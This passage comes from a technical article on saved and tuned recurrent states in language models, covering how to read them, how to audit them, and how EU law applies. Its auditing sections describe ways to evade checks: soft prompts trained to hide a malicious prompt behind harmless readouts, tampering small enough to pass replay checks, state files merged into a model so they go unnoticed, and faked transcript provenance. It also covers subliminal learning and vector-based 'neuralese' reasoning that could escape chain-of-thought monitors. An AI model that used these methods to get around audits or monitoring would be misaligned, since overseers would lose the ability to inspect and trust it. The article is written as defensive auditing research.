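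Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He argues that successive steps of a conversation share only the transcript and similar weights, which is too little for a persisting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also carries internal representations forward. They calculate that Llama 3 70B uses 64,000 links to earlier positions when it processes token 101. Each link carries 128 numbers, for a total of about 8.2 million.

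That is about two-thirds the size of Qwen3.5-4B's recurrent state. We can't tell from these counts whether the numbers represent anything like beliefs or intentions. But a recurrent model weakens Birch's premise because it can continue after someone deletes the transcript, as can a transformer with a saved cache.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider whether a mind could consist of the mechanisms that are active whenever a model adopts a particular persona. If so, a tuned state that produced the same persona in a new conversation could bring back the same individual without restoring any memories. This requires models to have distinct personas with natural boundaries. Beckmann and Butlin find only partial evidence for such boundaries, and it comes from transformers.

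#### Continuity without identity

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity consists of overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits with the right kind of cause. In one of his thought experiments, surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, because they are two people, and there is no good reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet each has as much continuity with him as a sole survivor would have had.

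Copying a state file creates a similar situation. If the captain has anything like memories and intentions, both copies have the same continuity with the saved captain. On Parfit's view, there is no further fact about which copy is really him. The argument also applies to two copies of a transformer's cache.

Continuity can also be partial. Rolling a state back an hour removes only the connections formed during that hour, and averaging two states might preserve some connections to both pasts. If the model changes, a transcript may carry over more of the character's memories than of its dispositions. In a recurrent state, unlike in a full cache, connections also weaken during ordinary use.

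If a state is tuned on an earlier captain's replies, that captain's traits help to cause the new captain's traits. The two are then linked by more than resemblance. This would preserve some of the continuity Parfit describes, even though the new captain has no memories of the earlier one and no conversation connects them.

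## How much of a saved state can be read?

The numbers in a saved state have no labels, but people can still inspect them in several ways, which work better for some questions than for others.

| Aim | Example question | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known property | Does this state come from a conversation in French? | A small classifier trained on labelled states |
| Name concepts | Which words does this state make the model more likely to use? | The state lens |
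| Recover the text | What did the user write? | A decoder trained to write out the original |
| Account for all behaviour | What will the model do in any conversation that starts from this state? | None yet |

Looking at individual numbers doesn't help with any of these. In the earlier look-up example, a layer stored two values as the row (3, 5). Another layer could swap the two keys and store the same values as (5, 3). A number's position therefore has no fixed meaning, so reading a state requires either the model's weights or many example states.

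### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a state. To train it, researchers collect many states, label each one and fit a weight w for every number in the state s, plus a constant b. In logistic regression, the most common kind, the predicted probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-(w·s + b)))

For the state (3, 5), weights of 1 and -1 and a constant of 0 give a score of -2, which corresponds to a probability of about 12 per cent.

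Young trained probes to predict whether Qwen3.5-4B would solve a programming problem correctly. The probes used the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. One layer's state has 524,288 numbers, while HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a probe with a weight for every number could fit the labels by chance. Young therefore reduced each state to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most between examples.

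The probe had an AUC of 0.93 when it read the best layer's state, compared with 0.90 when it read the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. Young treats the gap as descriptive. Both figures are for the best of many layers, and picking the best tends to inflate them.

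The probe may also have detected something simpler than the model's chance of success, such as the length or subject of the problem. A second probe that used only the problem's text would help rule this out. The clusters that Pióro and colleagues found raise the same doubt, because states still grouped by task when the answers were shuffled. A probe can only detect a property that somebody has thought of and labelled.

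### How the state lens works

The state lens doesn't need a list of properties. Wang and Reid adapted it from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for transformers in 2026. The state lens has five steps.

1. Run the model over 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text, each cut to at most 128 tokens.
2. At each position, calculate how a tiny change to each number in a layer's state would change the output of the last layer, both at that token and at later ones.
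3. Add up the effects on all these tokens, then average the totals over positions and passages. This gives one matrix of average effects for each layer.
4. To read a state, multiply it by its layer's matrix. The result has the same format as the last layer's output.
5. Use the model's own final normalisation and output weights to turn this result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and list the highest.

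In symbols, the lens for layer l is

J_l = average of ∂Z/∂s_l

where s_l is the layer's state and Z is the sum of the last layer's outputs. The readout is J_l s_l, converted into vocabulary scores. Nobody trains the lens on examples of concepts, because everything in it comes from the model's own derivatives.

Suppose a state has two numbers. On average, raising the first by 1 adds 0.3 to the score of "Seattle" and subtracts 0.1 from the score of "Boston", while raising the second by 1 adds 0.1 to "Seattle" and 0.2 to "Boston". If we ignore the normalisation, the state (3, 5) gives "Seattle" 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and "Boston" -0.3 + 1.0 = 0.7, so "Seattle" ranks first.

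The averages are only a rough guide to what a state does in a particular text. Wang and Reid compared derivatives at 200 positions in other passages, though for Mamba-2's residual stream rather than its state. The average cosine similarity was 0.03 in the first layer and 0.54 near the top of the model. The same change can therefore have quite different effects in two texts, especially in the lower layers.

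### What the lens recovers

Wang and Reid tested the lens on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. In one prompt, they asked what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The answer is Canada, and the intermediate concept is Seattle. They scored each concept by its best rank in any layer. A concept ranked first scores 1, one ranked tenth scores about 0.5, and one outside the top 100 scores 0.

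The table gives the average scores for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. The last column is a control in which Wang and Reid shuffled the numbers in the state before applying the lens.

| Type of prompt | State | Residual stream | Scrambled state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.795 | 0.460 | 0.164 |
| Correcting a typing error | 0.706 | 0.303 | 0.040 |
| Working across languages | 0.615 | 0.362 | 0.056 |
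| Questions with two steps | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.021 |
| Word association | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.022 |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The scrambled states scored far lower on most tasks, so the lens was not just listing words that would rank highly for any state. The exception was poetry, where the score was already low and scrambling cut it by only about half.

The comparison between the state and the residual stream depends on the method used to read the residual stream. On arithmetic, two older methods scored 0.647 and 0.666 when applied to the residual stream, so the state's advantage there is smaller than the table suggests. On typing errors, the older methods did no better than the Jacobian lens. Combining the readouts from the state and the residual stream worked better than either alone on five of the six tasks, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

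These scores also make the lens look easier to use than it is. Mamba-2 has 63 layers with a state lens, and a concept counts as found if it ranks highly in any of them. Someone who doesn't know the concept in advance has to look through 63 lists, or 630 entries if each list shows ten words, and most of the entries are presumably irrelevant. When Wang and Reid used only the middle half of the layers, the score fell to 0.589 for arithmetic and 0.444 for two-step questions.

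The state lens can show how long a concept stays readable. In one layer, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned. When another prompt asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is emerald, the model correctly answered 5, but "May" never entered the state lens's top 100. A concept can therefore affect the answer without appearing in the lens's top 100.

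In a third test, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words. Towards the end of a list, an average of 6.7 earlier words were in the lens's top five for at least one of Mamba-2's layers. The average was 3.1 with lenses for only 23 layers, and a different way of counting gave 18.6, so none of these numbers measures how much the state holds.

### Editing a state through the lens

If the lens identifies content that the model uses, changing that content should change the answer. Wang and Reid tested this by moving the state away from the lens's direction for one concept and towards its direction for another. In the simpler test, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country. An edit from Canada to Brazil succeeded if "Brazil" became one of the five most likely next tokens. In the harder test, the model had to use the new concept. For example, if the question was about language,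 an edit from Brazil to Mexico should change the answer to Spanish. The table shows the results of editing only the recurrent state.

| Model | New concept among the top five | Right answer for the new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 | 2 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 662 of 728 | 16 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (hybrid) | 489 of 621 | 5 of 90 |

Random edits of the same size almost never worked in the simpler test, so the direction of the edit mattered. The method also mattered, since an older way of swapping the two concepts succeeded in only 1 of 335 cases on Mamba-2. In the harder test, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 each gave one of the desired answers even without an edit. The edited models sometimes named the new concept instead of answering the question, which is like replying "Mexico" when asked for a language.

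Wang and Reid also removed up to ten of the lens's directions from Mamba-2's state at every token, in all 33 middle layers. All 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct. The model may have had the same information in its residual stream or in other layers, or it may not have needed the readable part of the state. Either way, a word the lens reads from a state may have little to do with the model's answer.

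The evidence is also limited because Wang and Reid scored only concepts that fit into a single token, which leaves out anything like "agree with the user unless the subject is medicine". The pure Mamba models they tested were small. Nemotron was their largest model and the only hybrid, but the lens did not cover its key-value cache, where a hybrid keeps most of its exact facts.

### Can someone recover the original text?

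In the scalar example with a gate of 0.9, different inputs can end at the same state, 5.61, so a state may not determine the text that produced it. But tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which rules out many alternatives. If the inputs must be whole numbers from 0 to 9, then 1, 2, 3 is the only sequence of three that ends at 5.61.

Rounding removes this advantage in longer texts. After 100 inputs, raising the first one by 1 changes the state by only 0.00003, which a 16-bit format would normally round away. Very long texts also outnumber the possible states. Qwen3.5-4B's state has about 403 million bits at four bytes per number. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token can carry 17 bits, so beyond about 24 million tokens some texts would have to share a state. A typical conversation is far shorter, so this limit doesn't protect it.

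*Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) constructs a network whose final state determines every input. The network stores each input in its own slice of the state and shifts the older slices along when a new input arrives. The state therefore needs as many slices as there are inputs, so a model with a fixed-size state can do this only for short texts.

Transformers are different because they produce a separate vector for each token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof that, under conditions that GPT-2 meets, no two texts produce the same set of last-layer vectors. The proof doesn't cover key-value caches, but a hybrid's cache also has separate entries for each token, so the text is probably easier to recover from the cache than from the recurrent state.

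In a simple enough model, one can read stored facts directly from the state. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, studied a simplified one-layer Mamba that had learned to memorise pairs of tokens. The raw state had no visible pattern. They multiplied it on one side by the weights that turn tokens into queries, and on the other by the weights that turn outputs into vocabulary scores. This produced a grid with a row and a column for every token, in which the stored pairs stood out.

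This worked because the layer's keys and values came almost directly from the tokens. In a deep model, the higher layers store mixtures that don't correspond to single tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that the state must also be large enough for the facts it stores. Koren and colleagues show that the size needed also grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

The best evidence for ordinary text comes from *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*. The researchers ran an unmodified Mamba model over a passage, then loaded its final state and convolution window into a decoder, a second copy of the model that they had trained on 200,000 passages to write out the original text.

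The ROUGE score measures the overlap between the original passage and the reconstruction, where 100 is a perfect match. For the model with 130 million parameters, the score was 98.6 for passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256 tokens. Tokens at the beginning of a passage were missing from the reconstruction up to six times as often as those at the end. Words like "the" appear in almost every passage and would produce some overlap even without the state, so a score of 66.6 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the information survived.

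Sensitive details were often wrong. In news text, the reconstructions from the 130-million-parameter model left out 50.8 per cent of numbers and 35.8 per cent of organisation names. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, these shares fell to 22.7 and 12.3 per cent. For 256 random number tokens, the smaller model's score was only 0.5. But the decoder had been trained on ordinary text, so a decoder trained on account numbers might recover more of them. The missing numbers may therefore still have been in the state. The successful reconstructions show that much of a short text can leak.

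A company that deletes a confidential letter but keeps the state computed from it may still have much of the letter. Someone who obtains the state file and the matching model could train a decoder to recover the text, or just load the file and ask the model what the letter was about. The experiments only cover texts of up to 256 tokens, so they don't show how much of a long document someone could recover.

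### Models that describe activations in words

An investigator may prefer to ask questions about activations rather than decode them into text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how to train a language model, called an oracle, to answer such questions. Researchers record activation vectors from the model they want to study, then add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt. The rest of the prompt is a question, such as whether the text the studied model had read was in French. The training tasks include answering yes-or-no questions, predicting the text before or after the recorded point, and answering questions about a system prompt. Researchers test the oracle on information that is in the activations but not in the text the studied model had read.

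The oracle is usually a copy of the model under study, with a LoRA added. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) built one this way for Qwen3.6-27B and trained it for 4,500 steps on activations from every layer. Qwen3.6-27B is a hybrid, but the oracle received only its residual stream, not its recurrent state.

The answers are not yet reliable. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucination and vagueness among the main problems. Oracles are also difficult to evaluate, because an oracle can reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that, which may look like reading the model's internal state. Bauer and colleagues changed the training data, used more layers and adjusted how they add the activations, but they call the capability gains marginal.

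Oracles also often answer even when their confidence is low and they should decline, according to an earlier finding quoted in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). One remedy is to sample several answers and keep an answer only if it comes up often enough. This removes random guesses but would not remove a mistake the oracle makes every time.

An oracle can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words. Fine-tuning can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, so if it doesn't mention deception, for example, the concept may be absent or the oracle may be unable to report it.

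Wang and Reid tried something similar without training an oracle. They added a word's direction to the state and asked the same model what the injected thought was about. They also wrote the start of the model's answer, which said that it had noticed an injected thought. Nemotron named the word in 93 of 99 cases and Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, but Mamba-2 did so in only 4 of 99 and Mamba-1 in none. The injected signal was eight times as strong as the average activation, so even the good results don't show that these models can report the normal contents of their states.

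None of these oracles takes a recurrent state as input. One could build such an oracle by loading the state into a copy of the same model and training the copy to answer questions about it, much as the auto-encoder was trained to write out the text. To cover tuned states, the training set would need many whose purposes are known. At Young's rate of three minutes per state, tuning 1,000 states would take 50 hours on one graphics processor.

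### Tuned states

A tuned state has no original text to recover, so a decoder given one would still write something, but there would be nothing to compare it with. Wang and Reid tested only states computed from ordinary text. Young probed the state at the end of each prompt and doesn't report any attempt to read the tuned starting state. *WriteSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders, which break an array down into a small number of learned features, to recurrent states. Someone could also try this method on a tuned state.

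Research on soft prompts, the virtual tokens that prompt tuning produces, gives a reason for caution. A common way to interpret a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary. The resulting words often seem unrelated to the task. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that one can even choose the words in advance. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large with the loss

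task error + 0.01 × distance from a chosen text

The chosen texts were instructions for 32 unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, soft prompts trained with a chosen text averaged 91.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.4 per cent for those trained without one, and their nearest words matched the chosen text almost perfectly. On four of the five tasks, the overlap was at least 94 per cent, and accuracy fell by about 2 per cent or less. The effect was stronger in larger models. Khashabi and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this effect to hide a malicious prompt behind harmless words.

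The result doesn't apply directly to the state lens. Replacing a vector with its nearest word discards the small differences that make the soft prompt work, while the lens uses every number in the state. The lens also estimates the state's effect on later output, which the nearest word doesn't show. But a state could also be tuned with Khashabi and colleagues' method of training for a task and a chosen readout at once.

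In Mamba-2, the lens turns each layer's state into 2,560 numbers. A lens for Qwen3.5-4B with the same number of outputs would turn 524,288 numbers into 2,560. Because the lens is linear, someone could change a layer's state in at least 521,728 independent directions without changing that layer's readout. Many of these changes might do nothing, but others could affect the model in ways that the average derivatives miss.

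Averaging is especially likely to hide behaviour that depends on a rare condition. Suppose that raising one number in the state adds 4 to the score of "refuse" in one passage out of 1,000 and has no effect in the others. The average effect is 0.004, so "refuse" would probably not appear near the top of the list, even though the model might refuse every time in that one kind of text.

Wang and Reid also excluded from their averages the first 16 tokens of each passage, where a tuned starting state has its strongest effect. Their passages began from a state of zeros, so a tuned state may be far from any state the averages describe. A first test would be to tune states on tasks with obvious vocabulary, such as cooking or sailing, and check whether the lens ranks related words higher for those states than for scrambled copies of them.

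Anyone who has the weights and a saved state can calculate the model's next-token probabilities for any particular text that follows the state. A complete account of the state would have to cover every such text, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens there are about 10⁵¹ possible prompts of just ten tokens, which is too many to check.

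## How can behaviour set by a state file be audited?

An audit has to cover a model's weights and everything the service loads alongside them, including any state file. An auditor can check the weights by computing a checksum of the weights file, a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and comparing it with the developer's published checksum. But a state file can change the model's behaviour while the weights still match. Young's tuned state raised Qwen3.5-4B's programming score by about 24 points without changing any weights.

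| Part of the system | What a person can read | How long it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing directly | At every token |
| Written prompt | Every word | As long as the state or the key-value cache retains it |
| LoRA | The training data, if the developer kept them | At every token |
| Computed state | The text behind it, if the operator kept it | It fades, but its effect on the replies can last |
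| Tuned state | The training data, if the developer kept them | It fades, but its effect on the replies can last |
| State offset | The training data, if the developer kept them | At every token |

Testing each part separately can miss an effect that only a combination produces. For example, a state tuned on medical dialogues may weaken a prompt's instruction to decline medical questions. A service with three prompts, ten states and four LoRAs has 120 combinations, so an auditor would probably start with the ones most users get. Identifying those requires a log of which files the service loaded for each conversation.

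### Replaying a computed state

If the operator kept the text, an auditor can recompute the state and compare it with the saved file.

1. Load the weights, check their checksum and set the starting state named in the record, which is usually all zeros.
2. Run the model over the recorded token numbers. The text alone may not be enough, because the software can split it into different tokens from the ones the model originally generated.
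3. For each layer, calculate the relative difference between the saved state S and the replayed state R, d = ||S - R|| / ||R||, where ||R|| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in R.
4. Compare d with the differences between several replays of the same text.

The last step is necessary because rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. In the scalar example, the inputs 1, 2 and 3 produce a state of 5.61. A file containing 5.62 differs from that by 0.2 per cent, and one containing 6.61 by 18 per cent. If replays differ from each other by up to 0.5 per cent, the first file passes and the second fails. Each layer of a real model needs its own tolerance, because higher layers also receive the rounding errors of the layers below.

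Replay is cheap, since Qwen3.5-9B needs only about half a second to process 10,000 tokens.

Someone could still hide a small deliberate change within the tolerance. Rounding errors tend to point in many directions and partly cancel out, whereas gradient descent can find a change whose parts all shift the model's output in the same direction. Young's tuned state for Qwen worked even though its values were very small, but no published study appears to have tested whether a change that small could pass a replay check and still affect the answers. Discarding the saved file and continuing from the replayed state removes this risk for future conversations. An auditor investigating past behaviour would have to test both the saved and the replayed state.

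Replay also can't show how the transcript was produced. Suppose an operator uses a tuned state to produce a conversation, then runs the transcript through the model from a state of zeros and saves the result. The file passes the check, although the tuned state influenced every reply. To detect this, the auditor can calculate how probable each recorded reply was from the claimed starting state. If the model always picked the most likely token, the recorded tokens should be the most likely ones from that state, apart from near-ties. If it sampled at random, only a long run of improbable tokens would be suspicious.

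The following record is for an invented travel company that starts every conversation from a state computed from its booking rules.

| Entry | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | RWKV-7 with 2.9 billion parameters, and the checksum of its weights | Replay the text with the right weights |
| Starting state | Zeros | Check that no tuned state lies underneath |
| Source | Version 12 of the rules, as text and as 3,000 token numbers | Read the source and replay it |
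| Software | Program version, number format and processor | Reproduce the rounding as closely as possible |
| State file | Checksum, and a list of the extras saved with the matrices | Notice later changes or missing parts |
| Replay result | Largest difference in each layer, and the tolerance | Repeat the comparison |
| Use | Conversations that loaded the file | Find the users whom an error affected |

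The record describes a file, but the operator could load a different one. The serving software can log the checksum of every state it loads, which helps an honest operator find mistakes. An auditor who doesn't trust the operator could send the same prompts to the live service and to a private copy of the audited combination, and look for differences larger than rounding error would explain.

If a user carries a state through many sessions, each record should include the checksum of the file that the session started from. The auditor can then replay one session without the others. But this only checks what that session added, because any fault in the starting file affects both the original result and the replay. If someone has tampered with one session out of 64, a random check of five sessions has only an 8 per cent chance of including it, so full assurance requires replaying every session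 from the first.

### Keeping a record of a tuned state

No known text produces a tuned state, so the record has to describe how the developer made the state and how the model behaves with it. Young's experiment provides most of the details needed for an example record.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3.5-4B, and the checksum of its weights |
| Training data | About 48 Python solutions written by the untuned model and confirmed by automatic tests, with the checksum of the dataset |
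| Code and settings | Version of the training code, Adam optimiser, learning rate 0.001, 20 steps, batch size 1, random seed |
| State file | Checksum, number format and scaling factor α = 0.07 |
| Tests on the intended task | Scores with and without the state on 84 other problems, and lists of the problems newly solved and newly failed |
| Other tests | Mathematics, refusals, factual questions and long conversations |
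| Approval | Intended use, and the person responsible |

A program may multiply the saved numbers by a scaling factor, α, when it loads them. The same file, with the same checksum, can therefore have quite different effects, as Young's tests of α on Falcon-H1-7B showed.

An auditor can repeat a three-minute training run, but the new file is unlikely to match the original exactly because the random seed and rounding both affect the result. The auditor therefore has to compare how the model behaves with each file. Young's ten Qwen runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a retrained state that scored ten points lower than the original would suggest that the training record was wrong or incomplete. A similar score would be much weaker evidence that the record was right, because a developer could have added unrecorded examples that affect only subjects the test did not cover.

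Reading the training data can also fail to reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on these numbers, also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. The researchers trained the model's weights, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a starting state. Young's training solutions came from the untuned model, so there was no hidden preference to pass on, but another developer might use a modified model to write the examples.

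An average score doesn't show which answers got worse. In one of Young's runs, the tuned state raised the number of solved problems by 19, but the model failed four that it had solved before. After one LoRA run, the model solved three more problems overall but failed 14 that it had solved before. Tuning only the last eight layers gave a smaller improvement, but the model still solved every problem it had solved before. A company that relies on particular answers should compare the model's answers with and without tuning, question by question.

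The results of behavioural tests also depend on when and what the auditor asks. A tuned state acts most strongly at the start of a conversation, so short conversations are best for detecting its direct effect, while long ones show whether the model's replies sustain that effect. Behaviour that appears only on rare prompts is harder to catch, as it is in a fine-tuned model. If a state changes the model's behaviour on one prompt in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including one that reveals the change.

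### Publishing prompts and publishing states

Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Outsiders can search a published prompt for a sentence that might explain odd behaviour, but they have to trust that the company uses the prompt it published.

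Publishing Young's tuned state would give auditors 12.6 million numbers and no text to search. The developer could add a description such as "improves Python programming", but nobody could check it by reading the file. Translating the numbers into words would not be a reliable check either, since Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts whose nearest words were unrelated to what the prompts did.

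The training examples are the closest equivalent to a published prompt, because a person can read them. Unlike a prompt, though, they are not the model's input, so they are only evidence of what the state might do. A reader of Young's 48 solutions would guess that the state affected programming, but probably not that it would also raise scores on school mathematics. A developer could also try to write a prompt that imitates the state, report how often the two lead to the same answers, and use the disagreements to find what the prompt leaves out.

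### Files that users share

Public state files often come with much less information than this. *RWKV States*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes its files in one line as states tuned on a named dataset for answering questions from retrieved documents. The file names suggest a base model of 3 billion parameters, but the page doesn't give the exact model, training settings, a checksum or test results. Someone who downloads a file could load it into the wrong version of the model, and has no published score to compare the result with.

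The file format creates a separate risk to the user's computer. RWKV's tuning software saves states as .pth files, the usual extension for the machine-learning library PyTorch. These files normally use a Python format called pickle, which can contain instructions that run when a program opens the file. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function has by default accepted only arrays and a few other simple types. Older versions and programs that turn this restriction off are still exposed. The safetensors format avoids the problem because it stores only arrays and a short description of them.

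A user can reduce the risk by keeping PyTorch up to date, preferring safetensors and opening unknown .pth files only on an isolated machine. These steps don't make the model's behaviour safe, because a file that contains only numbers can still change its answers.

Anyone who inspects what the server loads can see a separate state file, but a checksum of the weights does not detect it. A developer can instead use RWKV's merging script to put the state into the model file, which then looks like any other model. The merged file's checksum differs from the original's, and an auditor who has both files can compare them array by array, find the starting state and test it separately. Without the original, the auditor may see no sign of the tuning unless they look for starting values other than zero.

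Kang and colleagues warn that their tuning method, which takes little compute, could also help people adapt models to harmful or biased data, and they call for constraints on fine-tuning and for monitoring. Other kinds of tuning can also take little compute, since training a LoRA in Young's experiment took about five minutes on the same processor. Constraints are difficult to enforce on a model that people can run on their own computers. Monitoring is more practical for sites that host files and services that let customers upload them. A service could load only states with approved checksums, and sign the states it computes itself so that it can reject altered copies.

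### Does tuning a state make someone a model provider?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

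If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is normally a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². For models classed as posing systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵. The graphics processor that Young used can perform at most about 10¹⁴ operations per second, so three minutes of training took no more than about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. The lower threshold is nearly two million times as high, and the same processor would take more than ten years at full speed to reach it.

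State tuning, like most other fine-tuning, therefore falls far below the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as intentional, so that most developers can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. But the amount of computation used is a poor guide to how much a tuned state changes a model. Young's method more than doubled Qwen3.5-9B's programming score, although the model probably had much of that ability already. The Commission acknowledges that its approach may change as technology evolves. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

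The guidelines' rules on modification mention fine-tuning but not starting states, so it is unclear whether a state file that leaves the weights unchanged modifies the model or is closer to a prompt. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties if they publish the model's "parameters, including the weights". If the original developer released the weights but kept private a tuned state that its own service always loads, a regulator would have to decide whether that state counts as one of the parameters.

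If a modification did make a company a provider, the company's duties would cover only that modification. It would have to document its changes and its new sources of training data, much as in the example record above.

### What the AI Act requires in logs

The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and don't depend on how much computation a change used. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The rules were postponed and will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

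A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Loading a new tuned state could qualify. Suppose a recruitment tool passed its assessment with a state of zeros, and the company later loads a state tuned on its past hiring decisions. That change could matter legally because of its effect on applicants, even if the tuning took only three minutes.

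Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require logs to identify the state. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must name the reference database, among other things. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) reports that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. Two conversations could have the same logged input and model version but start from different states. Logging a SHA-256 checksum of the starting state would let an investigator tell them apart, and would add 32 bytes per conversation.

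### Personal data in a state

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers information about identifiable people even in a form that only a machine can read. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that personal data from the training set can remain "absorbed" in an AI model's parameters. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant risk that someone could obtain such data, either by extracting them directly or by asking the model questions. The assessment has to consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

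The opinion deals with models trained on personal data, so it applies more directly to tuned states than to computed ones. But the rule about encoded information comes from the general definition of personal data, so it would probably also cover a state computed from a customer's conversation. Since researchers have reconstructed much of a short text from a Mamba state, an operator would find it hard to argue that such a state was anonymous. The regulators may also treat a public model differently from one that only employees can use. By the same reasoning, a state on a public website would be riskier than one on a company's own server.

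Some tuned states are unlikely to count as anonymous. Young mentions Lina-Speech, a speech system that clones a voice by training the starting state. The EDPB's examples of models that can't be anonymous include a generative model fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

The EDPB also warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. A company that has tried the published ways of recovering text from a state cannot rule out that a better decoder would succeed.

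People can ask a company to erase their personal data, and a regulator can order deletion without such a request, as *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* explains. A single conversation may leave text in a log, a state in a prefix cache and copies of that state in later sessions. Removing one person's information from a state is difficult, so it may be easiest to delete every state computed after the information appeared. Back-ups may also hold old copies. In a report on the right to erasure, the EDPB (2026) said it might issue further guidance on deleting data from back-ups, including what "without undue delay" means there.

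Replay checks require the operator to keep the transcript, but data protection law may require its deletion. If the operator deletes the transcript but keeps the state, the auditor loses the evidence and personal data may remain in the state. The operator could instead set the same expiry date for the transcript and the state. The EDPB also advises companies to specify any legal obligation that justifies how long they keep personal data, so "we may need it for an audit" is probably too vague.

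### When memory is in vectors instead of words

State files are part of a wider worry that AI systems will reason and remember in vectors, which people can't read. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues imagine a model that passes vectors from its upper layers back to its lower ones, as well as the tokens it writes. They call this "neuralese" and suggest that it could carry more than a thousand times as much information as text. The model also uses neuralese for long-term memory, and its developers find its thoughts much harder to follow.

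Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that current models usually write out intermediate steps when they work on a hard problem, and that a monitor can search these steps for signs of bad intentions. The text isn't always a faithful account of the model's reasoning. But an ordinary transformer can pass a result from its upper layers to its lower ones only by writing a token, so long chains of reasoning have to go through text. A model that reasoned in vectors wouldn't have this constraint, so developers could lose this way of monitoring it.

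The hidden states of Mamba and RWKV are less of a departure than neuralese. Each layer's state passes to the same layer at the next token and can influence the layers above it, but not those below. A conclusion from a high layer can therefore return to the bottom layer only through a written token. Saving the state doesn't change this, so a saved state is closer to the scenario's long-term memory than to neuralese.

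People can't read a state file, but they can't read weights either, and auditors can test the model's behaviour in both cases. Testing works well for a tuned state that thousands of users share, because the file stays the same between tests and a problem that one user reports is likely to affect others, who can help confirm it. A tuned state is also easier to isolate than a change to the weights, because an auditor can set it back to zero and compare the answers.

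The reply is weaker when every user has a separate state that changes with each token. A service with a million users would have a million states to test, and an active user's state would change within hours of the test. Sampling can find common problems. If 1 per cent of the states cause some harmful behaviour, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But if the problem affects only 100 users out of a million, that chance is about 3 per cent. A company that stores memories as written notes can search all of them for a suspicious phrase. A company that stores states could run a probe on all of them, but the probe would detect only the property it was trained to detect.

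An auditor testing an individual user's state has to work on a copy, since otherwise the test questions would become part of the model's memory of that user. Even with a copy, the answers may reveal what the user told the model in private.

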